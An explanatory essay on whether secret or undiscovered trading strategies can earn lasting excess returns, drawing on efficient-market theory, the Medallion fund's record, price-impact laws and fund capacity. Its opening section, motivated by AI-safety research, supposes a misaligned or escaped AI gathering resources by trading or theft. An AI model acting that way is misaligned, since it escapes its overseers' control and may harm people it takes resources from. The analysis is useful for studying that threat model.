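# Secret and Undiscovered Strategies as a Source of Lasting Profit

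## What a secret edge is and why competition should remove it

A secret strategy is a profitable method that its user knows and competitors do not. It may be a rule for trading shares, a cheaper way of making a chemical, or a use for data that rivals ignore. Economists have mostly doubted that such methods stay highly profitable for long, because high profits give others a reason to look for their source. Yet a few firms have earned far more than their rivals for decades; the Medallion hedge fund is the usual example. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, raise the question again. If a great many capable agents look for ways to make money, can one of them still earn much more than the rest by knowing something they do not?

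Whether secret strategies can remain profitable affects estimates of how fast a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its designers intended, could gather resources. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) starts from the common argument that such an AI would probably seek resources because they help with almost any goal. It could trade for them or steal them. In the paper's basic model, the AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade and least from punished theft, so it trades if it expects punishment. It then has to make money in competition with everyone else, and its growth depends on what it can do that they cannot.

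Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, compare an escaped AI with an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The fund has 10,000 times as much money, so the employee needs about 13 years to catch up even if their capital doubles relative to the fund's every year. A commenter on the post noted that this assumption is generous, since an employee earning 10% a year against the fund's 5% would need nearly two centuries. But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, and Xu and Shulman suggest that this knowledge could be worth perhaps 10% of the fund's value. Their guess holds only if the strategies keep most of their value after a second party has them.

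### Terms and an example

An excess return is profit above what the same money would earn elsewhere at the same risk. An edge is whatever lets one party earn excess returns that its competitors do not, and a secret strategy is one kind of edge. An undiscovered strategy is a profitable method that nobody has found yet. Once someone finds it, it becomes their secret strategy until a competitor learns it or finds it independently.

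Suppose a share trades at $100, and investments of the same risk return 5% a year. One trader has noticed that a pattern in shipping records predicts the company's sales, and uses it to forecast that the share will be worth $115.50 in a year. At a 5% return, the right price today is $110. The trader buys 1,000 shares for $100,000 and, if the forecast holds, makes $15,500. The same money would have made $5,000 elsewhere, so the excess return is $10,500, or 10.5%.

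A second trader then finds the pattern and buys until the price reaches $106. Anyone who buys at $106 earns about 9%, an excess of 4 percentage points. More buyers push the price to $110, where the return is 5% and there is no excess. The first trader's existing shares have simply risen sooner than expected, but the trader will make less on the next trade. When the shipping records point to another cheap share, other people will already be bidding, and the price will reach its right level before anyone can buy much below it.

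### The efficient-market argument

*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Let Φ be a set of information, and let z be an asset's excess return, meaning its return minus the return investors expect from that kind of asset. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if E(z | Φ) = 0. Somebody who knows everything in Φ should then still expect an excess return of zero, whether from holding the asset or from following any trading rule based only on Φ.

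The case for expecting real markets to come close to this has four premises:

1. Enough traders have the information and understand what it implies for the price.
2. Traders who see an asset selling below its worth buy it, because they want the gain.
3. Their buying pushes the price up.
4. Neither trading costs nor a shortage of money stops them before the gap closes.

If all four hold, the excess return disappears. This can happen even if the average investor is quite ignorant, as long as informed investors have enough money. In Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, John Cochrane describes the result as a natural consequence of competition, relatively free entry and cheap information, and adds that real markets only approach it.

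The argument that competition should remove an edge assumes that other traders know the strategy, which is false while the strategy is secret. Fama wrote in 1970 that a market could be inefficient if some investors made consistently better evaluations of available information than those reflected in prices, or if some had monopolistic access to information, though the evidence then suggested that such access was uncommon. The argument therefore applies only after enough traders with enough money know the strategy, and it doesn't specify how long that takes.

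*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) makes a harsher version of this argument for AI. In its model, AI systems train on the same data with similar methods, arrive at similar forecasts and reduce one another's gains by trading on them. When every investor uses such systems, the excess return after the cost of the AI is exactly zero. The paper also calculates the half-life of a signal, a measurable pattern that helps predict a price. The half-life is the time in which the signal's excess return falls by half. It is about 58 months without AI and 18 months when 70% of investors use AI and the correlation between their systems' signals is 0.6.

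These figures come from a calibrated model, not from measured returns. The extra decay in Meng and Chen's formula is proportional to the correlation, so if the correlation is zero, the half-life goes back to 58 months, however many investors use AI. Their result is strong for agents that all know the same things, but it changes little for the holder of an unshared signal.

### Why prices cannot contain everything

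The efficient-market argument also has a problem when information costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody who paid for information would earn the money back. People would then stop paying for it, and prices could no longer reflect it.

Their model has a risky asset whose return is the sum of two parts. Any trader can pay a cost c to observe one part, but nobody can observe the other. All traders start out alike. Those who pay become informed, and the rest see only the price, though they know from experience how prices and returns are related. Uninformed traders also cannot observe the supply of the asset, which varies at random. When the price is high, they cannot tell whether informed traders have good news or the asset is scarce. Because of this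 noise, they can infer from the price only part of what the informed traders know.

As more traders pay for the information, the price gives more of it away. There are also fewer uninformed traders for each informed one to profit from. Traders keep switching until both groups expect to do equally well, which happens when

e^(ac) = √(V_U / V_I)

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, V_U is the variance of the return for somebody who sees only the price, and V_I is the variance for somebody who has paid for information. If ac is 0.1, the variance is 22% larger for the uninformed than for the informed. If ac is 0.01, it is only 2% larger, so cheap information leaves little gap between the two groups.

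Without noise, the model has no equilibrium whenever information is cheap enough to be worth buying. If anyone is informed, the price reveals everything, so each informed trader would do better to stop paying for information, but if no one is informed, someone can profit by buying it. Dow and Gorton, in a dictionary entry on noise traders, explain that economists introduced these traders, who trade for reasons other than information, partly to solve this problem, because without them a better-informed trader usually cannot profit. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, add that if passive investors earn exactly the passive return, one active investor's excess return, before costs, comes dollar for dollar from other active investors.

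### What the reply leaves open

Grossman and Stiglitz show that information can earn a return before costs, but after costs their informed and uninformed traders are equally well off. That return is enough to keep people searching. Their model does not explain how one trader could get far ahead of the others and stay there, because it assumes that everyone knows the information exists and can buy it at the same price c.

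In *Efficient Capital Markets*, a later review, Fama (1991) preferred a weaker form of the efficiency hypothesis, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost. If costs differ between traders, those with lower costs can still earn a surplus. Suppose a strategy will earn $40 million in total, and its finder had unusual expertise and spent only $1 million discovering it. A rival who does not know where to look would expect to spend $50 million on the search, so no rival has a reason to begin, and the finder makes a net profit of $39 million. If AI agents reduce the expected cost of the search to $5 million, rivals do have a reason to search, and the surplus lasts only until one of them succeeds.

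Using a strategy can also erase the evidence that would lead others to it. *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, an essay in the finance newsletter Capital Gains, describes a hypothetical investor whose clumsy selling would push a share down by 1% in a day. A trader who recognises the selling buys when the price has fallen 0.5%, and holds the share for a few days while it recovers. Somebody who later studies the records will see a slight dip on heavy volume, and may conclude that this kind of selling does not move prices.

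The concealment is only partial, so the trader may choose to earn less each year to lower the chance of being copied. In the essay's made-up example, the trader can earn $1 million a year with a 50% annual chance that somebody copies the strategy, or $500,000 a year with a 20% chance. If those chances stay constant, the strategy lasts two years on average in the first case and five in the second. The smaller annual profit therefore adds up to more, $2.5 million against $2 million, though an agent in a hurry would forgo the difference.

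How much value an edge loses also depends on what it consists of. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) contrasts an investor who visits a supplier and learns of strong orders with one whose AI model finds a subtle pattern in public reports. In Shimao's analysis, extra computing power is worth only what it reveals beyond the price and the investor's other information. In simulated markets where neural networks made the forecasts, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model fell by 44% as advanced AI spread, because prices already reflected much of the same analysis. The benefit remained well above the zero in Meng and Chen's limiting case. The supplier's news also loses some value, since a good model can guess part of it from public reports.

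### Secrecy and four other causes of lasting profit

A firm can beat its rivals for years without having a secret. It may be faster or larger, the law may protect it, it may be earning a return for taking a risk, or it may have been lucky. One way to judge whether secrecy explains its profits is to imagine that every competitor received a full description of its method. If secrecy was the cause, the profits would shrink as competitors used the method.

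When a firm's edge comes from speed or scale, competitors can know the strategy and still be unable to use it. A firm whose computers are beside the exchange's can buy before a rival that follows the same rule from another city. A firm that pays very low fees can profit from price gaps too small for anybody else. Replaying the strategy on past prices with a typical rival's delays and fees helps distinguish these advantages from secrecy. If the profit disappears, it depended on speed or scale. If most of it remains and rivals still do not trade that way, secrecy is the better explanation.

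Legal barriers also protect profit after a method becomes public. A patent holder publishes the method and keeps the profit, at least until the patent expires, and a sudden drop in profit on that date suggests that the patent was protecting it. In finance, the obvious barrier is the ban on insider trading. Company insiders often know things that would move the share price, and Cochrane notes in an essay for Chicago Booth that prices usually react strongly when such information comes out, which suggests that the ban keeps some of it out of prices. The test for a legal barrier is whether people outside the firm already know the method but would break the law by using it.

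Payment for risk is harder to rule out. Somebody who sells earthquake insurance collects premiums year after year, and competitors who understand the business perfectly well may not want it. The standard check is a regression, which Fama and French use in this form:

R − R_f = a + b(R_M − R_f) + s·SMB + h·HML + m·MOM + e

The left side is a fund's monthly return above that of a safe investment. R_M is the return of the whole share market. The next three terms are the returns from holding small companies over large ones, cheap companies over expensive ones, and recent winners over recent losers. The slopes b, s, h and m describe a mix of publicly known portfolios with the same exposures as the fund, and e is the month's unexplained remainder. The intercept a is the average return that this mix does not explain. If a is close to zero, investors could have earned about the same average return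 by holding this mix, without any secret.

A positive intercept is limited evidence of an edge, because the model may leave out some risks. For example, the data contain no losses from an earthquake that has not yet happened. Fama's 1991 review calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. Any test for excess returns also tests the model that defines a normal return, so an apparent excess return may mean only that the model is wrong.

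Luck has to be tested differently, since there may be no method to disclose. If 10,000 traders each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about ten of them would beat it ten years running. To account for this, Fama and French ran 10,000 simulations of American mutual fund returns in which no fund had any true excess return, then compared the spread of results with that of the real funds. After fees, few funds did well enough to suggest that skill covered their costs. Before fees, there were signs of both good and bad managers, but the differences were modest. Fama and French estimated that only about 2.3% of funds had a true excess return above 2.5% a year.

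Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, later showed that this test is too strict. The test's simulations sometimes gave a young fund too few months of data, and short histories produce extreme scores by chance, so the threshold for real funds was set too high. An earlier method, which had found many skilled managers, was too lenient and detected skill even in data that Harvey and Liu had built to contain none. Their corrected estimates fall between those of the two methods.

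A fund that passes the tests for both risk and luck probably has an edge, but we can't tell from its returns alone whether that edge is secret. Mutual funds are also an odd place to look for a secret edge. Beyond a certain amount, putting more money into a strategy lowers its total profit, and an owner who can already supply that amount has little reason to accept money from the public.

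## What the Medallion fund's record shows

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former code breaker, built the Medallion fund at his firm, Renaissance Technologies. Since 2005, only the firm's employees have been able to invest in it. Renaissance does not publish the fund's results, so outsiders take their yearly figures from Gregory Zuckerman's biography of Simons, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). A review by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, credits Zuckerman's persistence and the willingness of Simons's elderly early collaborators to finally talk.

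### Thirty-one years of returns

Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, analysed Zuckerman's figures in a December 2019 paper, *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* The fund returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to LeCompte's summary of the paper, *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* Because returns varied from year to year, the compound rate was 63.3%, which would turn $100 into $398.7 million over the period. The fund never lost money in a year before fees, and its smallest annual gain after the first two years was 31.5%. Cornell said in Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* that there had been nothing like it in thousands of papers on investment performance.

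After fees the average was 39.2%. Simons eventually raised the fees to 5% of assets and 44% of profits, Oster and Burton (2024) report in *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*. Compounded, the returns after fees turn $100 into roughly $2 million. Investors had one losing year, 1989, when they lost 4%. Duprey (2026) writes in *The Greatest Fund Ever?* that the fund has never had a losing year, which is true only before fees. The return before fees is the better measure of the fund's edge, because fees only divide the profit between the managers and the investors, who since 2005 have largely been the same people.

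Cornell also ran a regression like the one Fama and French use for mutual funds to check whether the returns were compensation for risk. The slope on the share market was about −1.0, so Medallion tended to do better when shares did worse. The slopes on small companies and cheap companies were also negative, though too small to distinguish from zero. If a safe investment pays 3% a year and shares pay 8 points more, a fund with a slope of −1 should earn 3 − 8 = −5%. Medallion earned 66%, which leaves about 71 points unexplained.

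Zuckerman's figures are annual, so the regression has only 31 data points and the slopes are rough. This matters little here because even if the true slope were +1, exposure to the share market would explain only 8 of the 66 percentage points. The regression could still miss the risk of a rare disaster that did not happen in those years. But the period included two severe disasters for other investors, the dot-com crash and the financial crisis, during which Medallion earned 56.6% and 74.6% before fees.

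### The comparison with perfect timing

To show how large these returns are, Cornell imagined an investor who always knows whether American shares or Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) will return more in the coming month, and holds whichever will. From 1988 to 2018, this investor would have turned $100 into $331,288, less than a thousandth of Medallion's total before fees.

LeCompte gives the investor's growth rate as 39.8% a year, but growing from $100 to $331,288 in 31 years takes only 29.9% a year, because (331,288 / 100)^(1/31) = 1.299. At 39.8%, the total would have been about $3.2 million. The lower rate is also more plausible, because avoiding every bad month yields about 30% a year if shares beat bills by 0.7 points in an average month, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

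The comparison sets a weaker upper limit on returns than it sounds, because Cornell's investor makes one decision a month about one asset and never borrows. Someone with the same foresight who borrowed a dollar at the Treasury bill rate for every dollar of their own would have earned roughly 60% a year, close to Medallion's rate. Medallion borrowed and made millions of decisions, each with very little foresight.

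### How the fund trades

Simons first traded commodities based on judgements about supply and demand, and found it gut-wrenching. He then recruited mathematicians, among them Leonard Baum and James Ax, to look for statistical patterns in prices. Oster and Burton describe Medallion's first two years as mixed. The fund then concentrated on short-term trading and gained about 55% after fees in 1990. PWL Capital (2020) reports that Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, speech recognition specialists whom Simons had hired from IBM, got the methods to work for shares in 1995.

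The fund constantly opens and closes thousands of positions, each based on a weak signal. Some gain when a price rises and others when it falls. Duprey reports that every researcher contributes to a single code base, and Simons told an audience at MIT in 2010 that the firm makes sure "everyone knows what everyone else is doing". With one shared model, if one signal points to buying 100 shares of a company and another to selling 80, the firm can place one order for 20 and pay much less in trading costs.

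Renaissance also keeps changing the model. According to Duprey, it added text analysis, machine learning and new kinds of data as older signals became crowded (used by many traders at once). The 31-year record therefore comes from a long series of strategies, and an individual signal may have lasted only a small part of that time.

### How a 50.75% win rate becomes a steady profit

LeCompte reports that Medallion was right on 50.75% of millions of trades. The figure comes from a remark by Mercer in Zuckerman's book, so it is approximate, but it shows how the fund can rarely lose money despite being wrong on almost half its trades.

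A trade that gains $1 if the forecast is right and loses $1 if it is wrong has an expected gain of $0.5075 − $0.4925 = $0.015 and a standard deviation of almost exactly $1. Over N independent trades, the expected gain is $0.015 × N, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of N, so luck matters less relative to expected profit as the number of trades increases.

| Independent trades | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of a profit |
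|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $15 | $32 | 68% |
| 10,000 | $150 | $100 | 93% |
| 100,000 | $1,500 | $316 | over 99.999% |
| 1,000,000 | $15,000 | $1,000 | practically certain |

Independence between trades matters a great deal. If every pair of trades has a correlation of just 0.001, the standard deviation over a million trades is about $31,600 instead of $1,000, and the chance of a profit falls back to 68%. A million such trades are no safer than a thousand independent ones. A firm that wants steady profits needs signals that fail at different times, which is one reason to keep looking for new signals even when the old ones still work.

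Trading costs matter just as much. A trader who expects to gain 1.5 cents a trade but pays two cents in costs loses money on the same forecasts. Part of that cost is price impact, which is how much a trader's own orders move the price against them. The strategy therefore depends on low trading costs, and a rival who stole only the list of signals might not be able to profit from it.

### Borrowing and the Senate inquiry

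The best public evidence on Medallion's borrowing comes from a US Senate subcommittee, which investigated "basket options" in 2014. A bank held a basket of securities in its own name, let Renaissance direct the trading, and sold Renaissance an option that paid out the basket's profits. This let Renaissance borrow far more than a broker could normally lend to a customer. Renaissance also treated gains on short-term trades as long-term gains, which are taxed at a lower rate. The tax authorities disputed this treatment, and in 2021 Renaissance's executives settled for as much as $7 billion.

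According to the subcommittee, Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested. It made between 26 million and 39 million trades a year and held many positions for only seconds, as Institutional Investor's *The Morning Brief* reported. Brown testified that the models, without borrowing, produced modest returns with very low volatility.

Simple arithmetic supports Brown's description. A fund with $1 of its own and $17 of loans holds $18 of positions. If the loans cost 3% a year, it needs a return of only 6.5% on the positions to make 66% on its own money: 18 × 6.5% − 17 × 3% = 66%. But a fall of 5.6% in the positions would wipe the fund out. Medallion need not have borrowed this much all the time, but a fund can borrow close to this much only if its losses are very small.

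Borrowing therefore explains much of Medallion's high returns, but not why its underlying trades made money. Borrowing increases gains and fluctuations together, so a fairer measure is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation. Medallion's standard deviation before fees was 31.7%, and with a safe return of 3% the ratio is (66.1 − 3) / 31.7, or about 2. For the share market, with a return 8 percentage points above the safe one and a standard deviation of perhaps 17%, the ratio is a little under 0.5. An investor who triples their holding of shares with borrowed money triples both numbers, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

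### Why Medallion stays small

Simons believed that the algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large. An advantage of a cent or two per trade disappears when orders are big enough to move the price by more than that. Oster and Burton report that Medallion stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993, removed all outside investors in 2005, and paid out its profits every year to keep the fund at around $10 billion.

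Once the fund reaches its size limit, its owners can't compound their profits inside it. If $10 billion could compound at 66% for ten years, it would become about $1.6 trillion. If the fund stays at $10 billion and pays out its profits, the same return produces $66 billion over the decade. The owners become extremely wealthy, but their wealth grows by a roughly constant amount each year unless they can invest the profits equally well elsewhere. For the same reason, no investor ever turned $100 into $398.7 million.

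Renaissance's attempts to invest more money suggest that no equally good strategy was available for it. The funds it opened to the public follow different strategies from Medallion's and can hold more money. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while the public funds had double-digit losses. Before that year, two of the public funds managed $15 billion and $14.3 billion. After they merged at the end of 2023, the combined fund had $3.6 billion, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance’s 2024 Rebirth*.

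### How much of the record depends on secrecy

Nobody can observe how full disclosure would affect Medallion's profits, because Renaissance works to keep its methods secret. PWL Capital notes that Renaissance employees are under legally binding secrecy agreements. These agreements matter because the firm shares everything internally, so any researcher who left could take a lot of its knowledge with them.

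In 2003 the researchers Pavel Volfbeyn and Alexander Belopolsky left Renaissance for Millennium, a large rival hedge fund. Renaissance sued them and Millennium, accusing them of misusing trade secrets. Zuckerman writes that Millennium eventually agreed to dismiss both researchers and pay Renaissance $20 million. This is the nearest real case to Xu and Shulman's imagined employee who leaves a hedge fund with its strategies, although here the fund sued.

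Medallion still earned at least 31.5% before fees in every year through 2018, so the departures did not destroy its edge. It is hard to tell why. The two may have known too little of the system to rebuild it, the lawsuit may have stopped them in time, or Renaissance may have replaced whatever they knew. The lawsuit shows that Renaissance thought the knowledge had some value to a rival, but the settlement is a poor estimate of that value because both sides also wanted to end the case.

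Talent, the most obvious alternative to secrecy as an explanation for Medallion's returns, is evidently not sufficient without a type of trading that can exploit small patterns again and again. Renaissance has about 300 employees, 90 of them with doctorates in mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge*. Its public funds, however, have had ordinary results by comparison. Medallion's record also did not depend on Simons personally. Duprey puts the average return after fees at about 39% both before and after Simons gave up daily management in 2010, though the article is vague about the source of the later figures.

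Execution is harder to separate from secrecy. Other quantitative firms have fast computers, cheap access to exchanges and many scientists, yet Oster and Burton write that many tried and failed to reproduce Medallion's results. This suggests that Renaissance knows something they do not. Some of that knowledge may be about how to trade, such as how to split an order so that nobody notices it, in which case good execution is one of the secrets.

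Cornell concluded that there was "no adequate rational market explanation" for the record. Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend*, replied that this view rests on the conceit that investing is essentially a human activity. This only partly answers Cornell, who was asking whether the returns fit the theory of efficient markets. But Calvello's point bears on secrecy, because a system made of thousands of statistical patterns may have no simple idea at its centre for a former employee to remember and pass on, though somebody could still leak the whole system by copying the files.

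Secrecy is probably necessary for returns of this size, because many competitors with the same forecasts would quickly bid away an advantage of a cent or two per trade. But it is not sufficient, since a competitor with the forecasts would also need the execution, the loans and the people to keep the model up to date.

### One winner among thousands of funds

Medallion is famous because it did better than every other fund, but some fund would have the best record even if luck alone decided the results. Its lack of losing years is also weaker evidence against luck than it looks. If a fund with no edge makes money in three years out of four, as a typical share fund might, it has about one chance in 7,500 of making money 31 years running. Among 10,000 such funds, you would expect one or two to have a record like that.

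The size of the gains is much harder to explain by luck. From 1990 to 2018 Medallion earned at least 31.5% before fees every year. If a fund with no edge had a one-in-four chance of doing that in any one year, which is generous, its chance of doing it 29 years in a row would be 1 in 4^29, or about 1 in 300 million billion. There have been far too few funds for any of them to be likely to have such a record by luck.

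Fraud could also produce an implausibly smooth record. After Bernard Madoff's fund turned out to be a Ponzi scheme in 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated Renaissance. Simons later said the investigation found nothing. The Senate inquiry and the tax settlement are better evidence against fraud than Simons's word, because they involved trading records from banks and billions of dollars in tax on the profits.

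Medallion proves that an edge can last for decades, but we can infer very little from it about how long a typical secret strategy lasts. It is one extraordinary case, and we chose to look at it because its edge lasted. Nobody would have written a book about a fund whose secret strategy worked for three years and then failed, and nobody knows how many such funds there were. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) calls Medallion a useful counterexample for efficient-market theorists and says it "stands alone".

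### Results since 2024

Medallion returned 30% in 2024 on about $12 billion, according to a post by Zuckerman cited in Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Tech and Two Sigma lead 2024 quant gains*. The article does not specify whether this is before or after fees. If it is after fees of 5% and 44%, the trading itself made about 59%, which would be normal for the fund. If it is before fees, the return was worse than in any year from 1990 to 2018. Renaissance's two main public funds gained 22.7% and 15.6% that year, and the American share market gained 23%.

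The latest figures cover only the public funds. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*, citing Bloomberg, reported that they were up 12.3% and 22.4% for the year by the end of October 2026. October was a bad month for many hedge funds, partly because of worries about the prices of AI companies. But the public funds' results are a poor guide to Medallion's, since they differed so much in 2020, so we cannot use them to judge whether competitors' AI systems have begun to reduce Medallion's advantage.

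## How much money a hidden strategy can absorb

Medallion's limit of around $10 billion is its capacity, the amount beyond which adding money to a strategy lowers its total profit. Many other trading strategies have far smaller capacities. Capacity depends mainly on price impact.

### How a trader's own orders move the price

At any moment, sellers offer limited numbers of a company's shares at a range of prices, perhaps 500 at $100.00 and another 800 at $100.01. A trader who wants 1,000 has to pay the higher price for half of them. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) examined heavily traded shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that, for the most liquid of them, the amount available at the best price was typically about one ten-thousandth of a day's trading volume. A trader who wants to buy 1% of a day's volume therefore needs about 100 times the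 amount available at that price.

Traders deal with this by splitting a large order into small ones and waiting for new offers to appear. In the Tokyo data, an order for up to about 1% of the day's volume was typically split into around ten pieces. But sellers tended to raise their prices after each purchase, so the next piece cost more. The effect of a single piece faded slowly, and a buyer who kept buying pushed the price up again before it had fallen back.

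The buyer therefore pays more on average than the price at the time of the decision. Rej, Benichou and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs*, distinguish this cost from fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, which typically take about 0.01% of the amount traded in liquid markets. Those costs are the same for every dollar traded, so if they were the only ones, a profitable trade would remain profitable at a thousand times the size and capacity would be unlimited, as *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) points out. Price impact makes capacity finite because its cost per dollar grows with the size of the order.

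### The square-root law

Researchers have found that the average price impact of a large order is close to

I = Yσ√(Q / V)

where Q is the size of the whole order, V is the volume traded in a day, σ is the share's typical daily price movement, and Y is a number not far from 1. If σ is 2% and Y is 1, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by 0.4%.

Trading an order more slowly reduces its price impact surprisingly little. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one making up 1% of market trading while it runs and the other 0.1%. The second takes ten times as long but has essentially the same impact.

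The best evidence for the square-root law comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* Earlier studies mostly used the records of individual funds, which may not be typical, and their results varied. A square root has an exponent of 0.5, but *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) cites estimates of about 0.5 in Madrid and 0.7 in London. Sato and Kanazawa had data on every trading account on the Tokyo exchange for almost eight years. They measured the exponent separately for 942 liquid shares in the first half of the period and 1,357 in the second, and the average was 0.489. Their method also gave 0.489 for a simulated market with an exponent of exactly 0.5, so the small shortfall probably comes from the method. The average across 1,293 active traders was 0.493.

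Studies of other markets found similar results. Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, estimated 0.48 from about 190,000 futures orders placed by the hedge fund Capital Fund Management. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square root fitted 178 days of trading in Apple shares better than a straight line or a logarithm. Vasaikar had to infer which anonymous trades belonged to the same order, and a correction for bias cut the estimate of Y from 0.69 to 0.34. The Apple data are therefore stronger evidence for the square-root shape than for the value of Y.

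Researchers still dispute why the law holds. Bonart, in *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), starts from the idea that traders remove predictable patterns from prices, so the effects of one participant's orders add up like the steps of a random walk. The typical distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues object that a random walk has no average direction, whereas buying raises prices on average. They also think Bonart's explanation requires the market to recognise which anonymous trades belong together, and they doubt that it could.

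Keeping a strategy secret probably doesn't make it cheaper to trade. When Maitrier and colleagues scrambled the traders' identities in the Tokyo records, the resulting artificial orders followed the same square-root law as the real ones. Prices seem to respond to the quantity bought, regardless of who is buying or what they know.

### The best size for a trade

Suppose a trader expects to gain a on every dollar invested, before price impact. If the price rises with the square root of the amount bought so far, the average extra price paid is two-thirds of the final rise, and it also grows with the square root of Q. Call it c√Q per dollar. The total cost is then cQ^(3/2), the form on which Rej and colleagues see wide agreement, and the profit is

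P = aQ − cQ^(3/2)

The trader should keep buying until one more dollar adds nothing to profit:

a − (3/2)c√Q = 0, so Q* = (2a / 3c)²

At that size the impact cost per dollar, c√Q*, is two-thirds of a. The trader keeps the other third, so the profit is aQ*/3. Hey and colleagues find the same two-thirds for a long-lasting signal in a more detailed model, where impact fades over time.

For example, suppose a is 0.30% and the impact cost is 0.10% for a $1 million order. Then c is 0.001 / √1,000,000, or one millionth, and the best order size is (0.006 / 0.000003)² = 2,000², or $4 million. The profit is 0.30% of $4 million divided by three, which is $4,000.

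| Order size | Gain before impact | Impact cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $2 million | $6,000 | $2,830 | $3,170 |
| $4 million | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| $8 million | $24,000 | $22,630 | $1,370 |
| $9 million | $27,000 | $27,000 | $0 |
| $16 million | $48,000 | $64,000 | −$16,000 |

Trading too much is worse than trading too little. An order half the most profitable size still earns 79% of the maximum profit, but one double that size earns only 34%, and one four times that size loses money even though the forecast was right. Hey and colleagues found the same asymmetry with their estimates from real orders, so traders who underestimate the cost of large orders can lose money on a good signal.

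Doubling the edge to 0.60% raises the best size to $16 million and multiplies the profit by eight, to $32,000, because each dollar earns twice as much and the trader can invest four times as many dollars. Halving the edge cuts the profit to an eighth.

The example counts only the cost of buying. If the trader also has to sell quickly, at the same cost, c doubles, and both the best size and the profit fall to a quarter. A strategy's total capacity also depends on how many positions it can hold at once. With 250 positions of $4 million in different shares, it could use $1 billion.

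### What capacity does to growth

Money in a strategy can grow exponentially until it reaches the strategy's capacity. At 10% a month, $10,000 becomes $1 million in about 48 months, because ln(100) / ln(1.1) = 48.3. If the strategy could absorb any amount, the $1 million would grow to roughly $100 million over the next 48 months.

Now suppose its capacity is $1 million. The owner keeps that much invested and makes $100,000 a month. After another 48 months they have $5.8 million, plus whatever the profits have earned elsewhere. Their wealth, like that of Medallion's owners, now grows by a constant amount, so the growth rate falls from 10% a month at $1 million to 5% at $2 million and under 2% at $5.8 million.

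Starting with more money only means reaching the limit sooner. Somebody who begins with $100,000 reaches $1 million in 24 months instead of 48, then makes the same $100,000 a month. Borrowing has a similar effect. Real strategies also grow more slowly before they reach capacity, because price impact reduces the gain on each dollar as trades get larger. In the earlier example, a trade of $10,000 earns 0.29%, one of $1 million earns 0.20% and one of $4 million earns 0.10%.

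A high return on a small account is therefore not enough to estimate how rich a trader can become. We also need to know the strategy's capacity and how many other strategies the trader has.

### Why investors' money removes a fund's excess return

A manager with a good strategy and little capital can raise money from the public. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, explain why investors should then expect no excess return, however skilled the manager is. In their model, an investor in a fund of size q expects an excess return of

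E(r) = φ − C(q)/q − f

Here φ is the excess return the manager could earn before costs, C(q) is the total cost of investing the money (including price impact), and f is the fee as a fraction of the fund. The cost per dollar, C(q)/q, rises as the fund grows. Investors add money while E(r) is positive and withdraw it when E(r) is negative, so the fund settles at the size where E(r) is zero.

Suppose φ is 6% and the manager does best by actively investing $100 million, which gains $6 million and costs $3 million. If the fund has $150 million, the manager can hold the other $50 million in a market index. A 1.5% fee on the whole fund comes to $2.25 million, which leaves investors an excess return of $0.75 million, or 0.5%. That return attracts more money until the fund reaches $200 million. The fees are then $3 million, and investors do no better than in an index fund.

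Investors do not know φ in advance, so they estimate it from past returns. After a good year they raise their estimate and invest more, which removes the excess return they hoped for. In Berk's *Five Myths of Active Portfolio Management*, investors who know every manager's ability give their money to the best one first. Once growth has lowered that fund's expected return to the level of the second-best manager's, they invest with both, and so on down the list.

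Peter Lynch's record at Fidelity's Magellan fund shows how misleading percentage returns can be. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) report in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* that the fund's excess return before fees was 2% a month in Lynch's first five years, on average assets of about $40 million. In his last five years it was 0.2% a month, but the fund grew to more than $10 billion, so the amount it gained from the market rose from under $1 million a month to over $20 million. One manager's record does not prove that size caused the fall in returns. Across American funds, Berk and van Binsbergen found that differences in dollars gained persisted for up to ten years.

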